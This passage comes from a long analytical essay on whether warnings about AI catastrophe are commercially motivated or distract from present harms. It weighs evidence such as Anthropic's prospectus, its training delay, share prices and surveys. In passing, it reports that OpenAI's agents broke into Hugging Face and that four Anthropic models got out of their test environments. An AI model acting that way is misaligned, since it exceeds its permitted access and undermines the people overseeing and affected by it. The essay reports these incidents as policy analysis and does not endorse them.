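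Huang, of the chip maker Nvidia, also prefers existing law. He calls safety an engineering problem and thinks a company with an unsafe product should pause, while the rest should "run as fast as they can". In Hong (2026), *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*, he says the companies giving warnings are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have".

He is partly right, because Amodei has asked for antitrust permission so that rivals can agree to slow down, and antitrust law is meant to prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for regulation. But Amodei is also asking for new legal duties, including some that could stop his own company from releasing a model.

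Huang's claim that there is a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 is harder to defend. A very low estimate may be reasonable for such a short period, but he gives no more evidence for zero than others give for 10 per cent.

### The lead over China

The Indian Express reports that Trump has called the warnings a "hoax". In September he wrote that "whoever wins AI, WINS" and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also argued that casting doubt on AI helps China. On regulation, Sacks says that China will not accept the same constraints.

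American companies have little room to slow down. Amodei himself says they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On one index, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, was only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Freedom Bunker. If Amodei's 90-day wait delayed each new American model by the full 90 days while Chinese companies kept their pace, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations of models. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait, but the loss would still be substantial.

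Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI content. Those rules do little to slow the training of new models, so they are weak evidence against Sacks's argument. Kahn's comparison with the Cold War is better, since the United States regulated nuclear material strictly and still won.

Slowing down could also delay medical advances. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, even a short delay could lead to many deaths. Amodei replies that companies use perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of the value of existing AI, so people would keep gaining from it even if the models stopped improving. The percentages are his guess, and some cures may need better models.

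The main objection to racing is that it gives each side less time to test its systems, which raises the risk for everyone. Trump's slogan rests on the assumption that the winner can control what it has built. As in the example of two rival countries, the national claim depends on how great the danger is and whether each side could check that the other was holding back.

Amodei accepts part of this claim. He rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants to keep export controls while negotiating with China on safety. He and Trump both value the American lead in AI, but Amodei would give up some of it to make AI safer.

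### What those who dismiss the danger stand to gain

Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train and run AI, so a slowdown would threaten its sales. *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) notes that Amodei has also lobbied to limit exports of advanced chips to China, which gives Nvidia another reason to oppose him. Huang, Nvidia's CEO, said in January that "doomer messages" lead to policy that may affect the industry, but he conceded in the same interview that the people giving warnings say many sensible things (Landymore, *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*).

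LeCun's company would benefit if investors decided that language models were a dead end. That can't fully explain his views, since he held them before he founded the company. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which strict rules might harm, and he joined Meta's board in 2008. Y Combinator, the start-up investor run by Garry Tan, opposed California's SB 1047 and has backed Argil.

Meta has published many of its models and could lose from rules that make open-weight releases difficult. But Zuckerberg says the company devotes a significant majority of its computing power to products for users instead of self-improving AI. If so, Amodei's waiting period would hurt Meta less than it would hurt its rivals, and Zuckerberg's opposition to a slowdown is harder to attribute to self-interest.

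Many of these people, like critics on the left, suspect regulatory capture. Huang warned of it in January, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem*, and left-wing critics had already said that the warnings let AI companies shape the rules. The two groups disagree about whether the warnings are good for business. Jacobin called them a sales pitch, while LeCun calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

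Both groups want governments to use existing law. The left-wing critics also want tougher enforcement, stronger rights for workers and new rules against discrimination, while Sacks, Huang and Trump mostly use the argument to oppose new restrictions. When Amodei published his November proposal, Greg Casar called for an outright ban on AI too powerful to control, while Le Pogam thought the plan already gave officials too much power.

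Companies can benefit from weak rules as well as strict ones, so the risk of regulatory capture isn't enough to decide which side is right. A costly licence may protect Anthropic from start-ups, but Nvidia may benefit from having no licence at all, since licensing could reduce demand for its chips.

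## Do financial interests explain who warns?

People on both sides of this argument profit if the public believes them. That affects how much their statements should count as evidence, but it doesn't settle who is right.

### How much a warning should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how this works:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the danger is serious ÷ chance of it if the danger is not serious)

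Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the danger is serious. She then hears from one of three people. The figures in the table are invented.

| What she hears | Chance of this if the danger is serious | Chance of this if it is not | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shareholder warns | 60 per cent | 40 per cent | 27 per cent |
| An employee gives up his shares and warns | 6 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 50 per cent |
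| A chip seller dismisses the danger | 60 per cent | 80 per cent | 16 per cent |

The shareholder gains from warning and might well warn whether or not the danger is serious, so her warning raises the estimated probability of serious danger only from 20 to 27 per cent. Few employees would give up their shares in either case, but in this example they are four times as likely to do so if the danger is serious, so an employee who does raises the estimate from 20 to 50 per cent. The chip seller's denial lowers the estimate only slightly, because he would probably have denied the danger even if it were serious.

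The employee's sacrifice shows that he means what he says, but he could still be mistaken. This is why his warning in the example is only four times as likely if the danger is serious as if it is not, rather than a hundred times as likely.

Resignations are also easy to overrate. The 50 per cent applies to a particular employee whom the reader had in mind beforehand. If the company has 1,000 employees, about 15 would quit and warn even if the danger were not serious, and about 60 would if it were. The reader would learn nothing from hearing that one of them had done so, because that would happen either way, so she would need to know how many had.

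Warnings from colleagues also draw on some of the same evidence. Warnings from ten independent shareholders would raise her estimate from 20 to 94 per cent, but warnings from ten people who have read the same internal test results should count as closer to one warning than to ten.

### Researchers outside the companies

In an October 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander calls it "clearly false" that the warnings are a plot to promote AI companies, distract from present harms or capture regulators. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid.

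For the outside experts, he relies on a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Because that wording covers more than extinction, we can't tell how many saw a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. Seventy-two per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

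The survey supports a weaker conclusion than the one Alexander draws. He says outsiders are "just as concerned" as company staff, but he gives only combined figures, which can't show how the two groups compare. Still, company staff can't account for the whole result. Suppose that 51 per cent of respondents gave a figure of 10 per cent or more, and that a quarter of respondents worked for companies. Even if every company researcher gave such a figure, about 35 per cent of the academics must have done so too.

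Alexander also doesn't say what share of the invited researchers replied, which matters because worried people may be more likely to reply. If they were twice as likely as others, a result of 51 per cent would mean only about 34 per cent of those invited were worried. That would still be a large group, and most of them would have no AI company to promote. Academics aren't entirely independent, though, since companies fund some of their research and may later hire them.

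The theory that warnings are promotion also fits some of the best-known individuals poorly. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of catastrophe, while Yann LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Alexander overstates Hinton's independence when he writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, as Alexander also says, and resigned to speak about the danger.

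Others left AI companies and kept warning. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit that works on alignment, and later estimated a 50 per cent chance of doom soon after human-level AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon gave up shares when he left Anthropic.

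Alexander says there are dozens more. We can't weigh that number properly unless we know how many people without such fears left over the same years. People who leave may also gain from warning, because non-profits that campaign against AI risk depend on donors who share the fear. But they would probably earn far more by staying, so money is a poor explanation for their decision.

### Warnings from before the companies existed

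Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and asked governments to regulate it. He started OpenAI ten months later. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and suggested national or international oversight. After the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, he agreed to give $10 million to the cause.

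Alexander dates Amodei's concern to 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, citing the record of a debate about strategy that October between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In Amodei's own, slightly different account, he joined the field in 2014 to speed up medical research, soon saw that AI would also bring serious risks, and had begun working on them by 2016. In both accounts, he was worried years before he founded Anthropic in 2021, though by 2016 he already worked in the industry.

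In June 2015 Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Alexander counts this famous remark among the early warnings. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because Altman was co-founding OpenAI at the time, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's publication about the AI industry.

Alexander also repeats a New Yorker story about OpenAI in 2017. Amodei had hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who told executives how a coalition of AI laboratories might avoid a catastrophic race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" If Hedley remembers correctly, at least one of the company's leaders did not see the warning as a way to make money.

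The early statements are strong evidence that these men didn't make up the danger to sell their products, since they didn't have any yet. They are weaker evidence about what the same men say now, because a sincere believer can still think about profit when he decides when to speak, how forcefully, and which remedy to recommend.

Altman's later statements are consistent with that suspicion. In November 2023 he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and the only downside he named in a September 2024 essay was disruption to jobs. A reader of The Obsolete Newsletter suggested that Altman had used fear to win support for OpenAI, then dropped it when ignoring safety became more profitable. The newsletter's author largely accepted that this might have happened, but guessed that Altman had believed his own warnings in 2015.

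Altman began warning again in 2026. A financial explanation would require a new motive, and OpenAI's preparations to sell shares could be one. But OpenAI's own agents had also just broken into Hugging Face, which would worry a sincere person.

### Executives who play the danger down

In late 2024 The Obsolete Newsletter reviewed public statements by the heads of the largest technology companies and found that only Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. If talk of extinction helps to sell AI, these executives should use it often. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, thought the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped". In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Tim Cook of Apple avoided the question.

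There were partial exceptions. Sundar Pichai of Google said that humanity might lose control of the technology, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement.

Zuckerberg seems to have thought that such warnings were bad for business. In his book *Genius Makers*, Cade Metz describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

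People who believe the warnings are promotion can reply that Microsoft and Amazon could pay for AI out of the profits from their other products, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depended on investors who might be excited by frightening claims. That explains the difference between the two groups of executives fairly well, but it doesn't explain the warnings from academics or from people who resigned.

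### When belief and interest coincide

Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI partly because they thought it took too little care over safety, and they now own shares in Anthropic, the company they founded to do better. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to show that careful development is possible and so pressure competitors to copy it. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to stay near the front, and outsiders can't easily tell which one is behind a decision.

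The same problem affects Anthropic's promises to pause. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Someone who fears careless rivals could sincerely prefer the new rule, but so could someone who wants to keep selling AI. The old pledge would have been better evidence of Anthropic's beliefs because it applied even when the company would have lost its lead by stopping.

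Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, published on 26 October, gives a better view of what the company tells investors. It mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, pointed out that companies commonly list many risks before they go public.

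If fear attracts investors, Anthropic had reason to use it in its prospectus. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic also disclosed that four models had got out of their test environments, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, but added that it had found no evidence that they tried to evade human oversight. A company using fear to promote itself would be unlikely to stress that lack of evidence. But lawyers tend to keep such documents sober, so the prospectus is only moderate evidence against promotion.

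Mowshowitz also thinks recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Amodei wants the law to limit the speed of the same process. He may sincerely think that a careful company should achieve it first under strict rules, but investors who buy Anthropic's shares are still paying for something he considers dangerous.

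Anthropic also needs a great deal of money. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand but had committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power. The listing raised $81 billion, the largest amount on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Critics have noticed that Anthropic's warnings often come close in time to important commercial events. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially applied for a stock market listing. Most of the other dates in the table come from Tech Trenches, a programmer's blog.

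| Date in 2026 | Warning | Business event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | | Confidential application for a listing |
| 4 June | Co-founder Jack Clark co-writes *When AI builds itself* | |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay on slowing down | |
| 22 September | | Release of Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | | Publication of the prospectus |
| 9 November | | Release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | | First day of trading |
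| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | |

The blogger admits that he can't prove anyone timed the warnings. The pattern is also weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had so many business events. All three warnings came within 11 days of one, but so did 82 of the 183 days from June through November. Three warnings on random dates would all fall that close about 9 per cent of the time. The table also leaves out some of the company's launches, and including them would make a coincidence more likely. The last essay appeared after Anthropic had sold its shares, so it can't have raised the price the company received.

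The business events are better evidence that warnings did not stop Anthropic from competing. A week after Amodei's September essay, three people told Reuters that the company was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum (The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, 2026). Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three days later.

Some of the people who fear AI most have turned against Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco offices on the day of the listing, with Coxon among the speakers. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. If fear of AI is good advertising, these critics are helping to promote a company they want to stop.

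### The delayed training run and the 14-day rule

Anthropic offered more than a statement on 30 November. A *costly signal* is an act that supports a stated belief because it would be expensive for someone who did not hold that belief. The joint statement Altman and Brockman published that day is weak evidence by this standard. They said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but according to Tech Trenches they set no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

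Amodei announced several measures that news reports often confused. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Separately, it paused the general release of some new models until it could better detect misuse, and limited its own staff's use of one model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a release delay, but Anthropic could not have released the next model in November because its training had not begun.

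The training delay gave Anthropic time to protect its model weights (the trained parameters) from theft and to improve alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, began moving more than 100 others, and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

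The likely cost is large in dollars but small for a company of Anthropic's size. An analyst estimated that its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October. If the next model would add a fifth to that and its launch slipped by the full six weeks, Anthropic would lose about $1.9 billion in revenue, or 0.14 per cent of its market value of roughly $1.3 trillion.

A company with no fear of superintelligence might accept the delay for other reasons. Stolen weights would let a competitor copy the product, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to protect them. Amodei also writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that customers and the media sometimes respond the same way. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic takes security seriously, but only modest evidence that it fears losing control of AI.

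Anthropic seems to have sacrificed more in an earlier decision. Amodei said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Outsiders could see that the public couldn't use the model, but they couldn't rule out other motives for withholding it, such as a shortage of computing power.

The new delay is much harder to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training begins. The company also decides for itself when its preparations are good enough. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining of a new model by more than a month to prevent theft of its weights, and that safety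 measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue growth. The two descriptions probably refer to the same delay. If so, the prospectus would make the delay more believable, because a false statement to investors could lead to a lawsuit. It would also mean that Anthropic had disclosed the delay before Amodei wrote about it.

Anthropic gives up less under the 14-day rule. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Researchers can still use older models, and safety work is exempt. If the new model made researchers 20 per cent faster, they could do in just under 12 days what would take 14 without it, so the rule would delay Anthropic by just over two days per model. If the new model doubled their speed, the delay would be seven days. The rule would therefore become a stronger signal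 as AI got better at AI research, provided that Anthropic kept to it.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The gap isn't necessarily a sign of hypocrisy, because a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, while a law would make them wait too.

Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture have evaluators at Anthropic with "employee-like access", who could check whether the company follows the rule by looking at records of which projects used the new model. But according to Tech Trenches, Amodei did not say that anyone would check or publish such records. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research, and a project to make a model more reliable could easily make its successor more capable. Until outsiders can confirm that Anthropic follows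 the rule, it is closer to a promise than to a costly signal.

### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on the day of Amodei's essay, up 15.9 per cent, but this doesn't prove that fear is good marketing. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article for German investors, notes that nobody can show that the essay caused the rise.

The shares may have risen for several other reasons. The Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45 per cent that day, and Anthropic's shares had already gained about 11 per cent the previous Friday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at the close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. An analyst had also predicted further revenue growth. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists the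 index addition and the analyst's forecast as good news for the shares, and the training delay as bad news. Nolan reports that rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had also spread over the weekend, though Anthropic had not confirmed them.

The shares were very volatile. They fell 13 per cent from open to close on their first day and reached a low of $73.85 on 25 November. By 3 December they had risen to $121.04, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). They moved by 8 per cent or more on at least four of their first ten trading days, so a 16 per cent rise on one of those days is weak evidence about anything Amodei wrote.

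Even if the essay did cause the rise, we wouldn't know what investors liked about it. They might have thought that Anthropic's models must be extraordinarily powerful, that better security would prevent an expensive accident, or that new laws would hold back competitors. Only the first would support the claim that fear sells AI. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers can compare how the shares and the wider market move after many warnings, leaving out days with other important news. If the shares regularly rose after warnings but not after announcements of better security, the case that warnings work as promotion would be much stronger.

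## Do the warnings draw attention away from present harms?

A sincere warning can distract people from present harms as much as a cynical one. The distraction hypothesis combines three claims: that people who hear about extinction worry less about the damage AI already does, that journalists cover that damage less and funders give less money to address it, and that governments do less about it. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, voters might care about biased hiring software as much as ever while their legislature focuses on superintelligence instead.

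### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

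Participants then rated various risks. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later worried that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely the harm was within ten years and how great its impact would be. In the third, participants answered all three questions.

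The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The p-values shown are adjusted for the number of tests, since Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

| Question and scale | Study | Change for existential risks | Change for immediate risks |
|---|---|---|---|
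| Capability, 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.28 (p below 0.01) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.25 (p = 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.31 (p = 0.25) | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 2 | Not stated | +0.36 (p = 0.37) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 3 | Not stated | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 2 | Not stated | −0.42 (p = 0.051) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 3 | Not stated | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

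Six of the seven changes for immediate risks are increases, although only one is statistically clear. In every group of the third experiment, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. Its p-value is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the result is worth taking seriously. The drop did not recur in Study 3, and that study's published figures imply that a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely on any of the three 10-point scales.

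However, the two results on impact differ by more than chance would usually produce. Two differences between the studies might explain this. Participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Also, half the participants in Study 2 were British, but everyone in Study 3 was American, so its results can't show whether the effect was real in Britain.

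The experiments also tested something milder than what the critics fear. The critics say that stories about extinction replace stories about discrimination or fraud. The experiments compared people who read about extinction with people who read nothing, so nobody missed a story about present harms. Participants could also give every risk a high rating, whereas legislators have limited time and must choose which risks to address. By 2024, participants had also lived through a year of extinction warnings, so five more headlines may have added little.

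Longer exposure to the argument may change minds more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no control group. The survey measured views of existential risk, so it does not show whether they became less worried about anything else.

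### News coverage and money

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that extinction did not dominate news articles about AI's dangers. The study analysed 16,312 English-language articles that reported negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into more than one category.

| Kind of harm | Share of articles |
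|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6 per cent |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9 per cent |
| – of which privacy | 13.6 per cent |
| – of which discrimination | 13.0 per cent |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and loss of human contact | 14.2 per cent |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3 per cent |
| Existential | 7.2 per cent |
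| Environmental | 1.9 per cent |

Existential risk appeared in just over half as many articles as discrimination, but in almost four times as many as environmental damage, which AI is already causing.

These figures are approximate because GPT-4o sorted the articles. When the researchers compared its sorting of a sample with their own, they found it had put about 15 per cent of the items in a plainly wrong category. They reported only categories in which it found at least 70 per cent of the cases they had found. If it missed 30 per cent of the articles on existential risk and wrongly added none, the true share would be about 10 per cent. The count also leaves out most articles behind paywalls and treats a passing mention the same as a front-page story.

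The same team's second count shows that a category's label can mislead. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered 12,385 articles from six countries. In the United States, right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36 per cent of their articles, compared with 25 per cent for left-wing outlets. But the right-wing articles included complaints that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour. The left-wing articles included cases of mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Critics who say discrimination gets too little attention mostly mean cases like the mortgage software and the wrongful arrest.

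Neither count shows whether coverage changed after the letters of 2023, because both combine the whole period. A yearly count could also mislead, because the share of articles about present harms can fall while their number rises. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles on AI's dangers one year, 80 of them about present harms, and 200 the next year, 120 of them about present harms. The share has fallen from 80 to 60 per cent, but readers get 40 more articles about present harms. To know whether the warnings reduced coverage of present harms, we would have to know how many such articles the newspaper would have published without them.

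In 2023 Grunewald tried to estimate this effect from Google searches. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the people who fear extinction than to their critics. The study tested whether searches for 14 topics, people and organisations rose or fell when searches about existential risk increased, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten of the 14, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose, while searches for copyright and "AI ethics" fell.

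This is weak evidence, as Grunewald acknowledged, because other events could have influenced both kinds of search. Still, a critic may become better known because reporters ask her to respond to warnings of extinction, but that doesn't mean anyone has learned more about the harms she studies.

The critics' organisations continued to receive funding that year. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It also increased its yearly support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

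However, foundations can take months to approve a grant, so these decisions may have begun before the extinction statement. A few grants from 2023 also don't show where the money has gone since. We would need yearly figures for both causes, including how many people each employs, because a list of grants may never show that a researcher has moved from studying bias to studying superintelligence.

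### Official agendas and laws

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) believe that governments, rather than researchers, were distracted. They reviewed 167 academic papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to damage to the natural world. Researchers had studied bias especially closely. Yet the British AI summit of 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process, a set of talks among rich democracies, gave priority to catastrophes that were still speculative. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues call this a "visibility gap".

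The review is good evidence that governments had plenty of research on present harms available to them. It is weaker evidence that they ignored that research, because the review examined academic papers rather than official budgets, staff or meeting agendas.

The British summit's programme supports their complaint. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international talks and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable and compare it with climate summits, which concentrate on global warming rather than local air pollution. The comparison works only if someone else deals with bias and job losses. When Britain later told its AI Security Institute not to work on bias, it took the subject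 away from a body with some of the best access to new models. This is the clearest example of an official body turning away from a present harm. But the decision came three days after JD Vance's speech against AI regulation, so fear of extinction may have had little to do with it.

Kayser-Bril's claim that official lists of AI's risks left out societal collapse until 2023 is partly wrong. A White House report from October 2016, which MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes at length, describes a scenario with "humans no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". Kayser-Bril refers to an American document from that year without naming it, and he may have meant a second report, on automation and the economy, which the White House (2016) released in December. This doesn't affect his claim about European documents.

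He is right that priorities changed, though. The October report concluded that fears of superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because governments should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. The best preparation for a speculative danger, according to the report, was to tackle existing problems with security, privacy and safety while paying for some long-term research. By 2025 California had a law specifically about catastrophic risk from the largest models, which does nothing for a job applicant rejected by a small program that falls below its threshold.

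However, there is little sign that lawmakers neglected present harms in favor of catastrophic ones. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes while vetoing the main bill on catastrophic risk. When Donald Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order, he ended its protections against discrimination and fraud as well as its reporting rules. In the second half of 2023, members of Congress introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, election interference and deepfakes. Those bills show interest but not much more, because introducing a bill is far easier than passing one.

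These cases suggest that both kinds of rule depend on whether a government wants to regulate AI at all. That makes a smaller distraction effect hard to detect. A government keen to regulate may pass more laws of both kinds, even if the time its officials spend on superintelligence delays their work on hiring software.

### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument formally in order to test it. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so they are not neutral judges. Readers can still check their reasoning. The argument they reconstruct has two premises:

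1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI in their proposals.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

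They accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the alarm, and that more investment could also pay for work on present harms.

They also accept that AI executives have a great deal of influence over policy, but point out that executives in other industries do too, and that tobacco and energy companies gained theirs while playing down risks. Companies can therefore be influential without talking about extinction, but such talk may still give them extra influence.

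On the third effect, they find little evidence that companies mainly talk about the future. When Gemini produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures in 2024, Google's chief executive called the results unacceptable and withdrew the feature for more testing. But a company has to respond to a public embarrassment, so this is weak evidence of what its executives would choose to discuss.

Their main evidence against the fourth effect is California's record in 2024, especially the governor's veto. The veto is weaker evidence now, because he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk a year later. The deepfake laws are stronger evidence, because they show that one legislature can work on both present harms and catastrophic risk.

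Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention to one problem does not always reduce attention to another. But they concede that "some" distraction is possible, since the two causes sometimes need different work. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data may make a chatbot fairer but do little to keep a superintelligent system under control.

That concession matters more than their overall verdict that the argument is largely unsupported. They reconstruct the argument so that critics must defend four effects at once, but the critics need only one. If a regulator moved half its staff from discrimination cases to testing frontier models because ministers feared extinction, that would be distraction, whatever happened to investment or news coverage. Swoboda and colleagues show that critics have not proved such shifts are common, which leaves open whether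 they are rare.

### Present harms that add up

The dispute depends on treating present harms and existential risk as separate subjects. Some people who give the warnings encourage this view. In a 2023 interview, Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns were different from Gebru's, and that hers were not "existentially serious".

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, rejects the separation between present harms and existential risk. The usual warning describes what she calls a *decisive* risk, in which one extremely capable system causes a sudden catastrophe. An *accumulative* risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, each of which leaves society less able to cope with the next. Eventually, a shock that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

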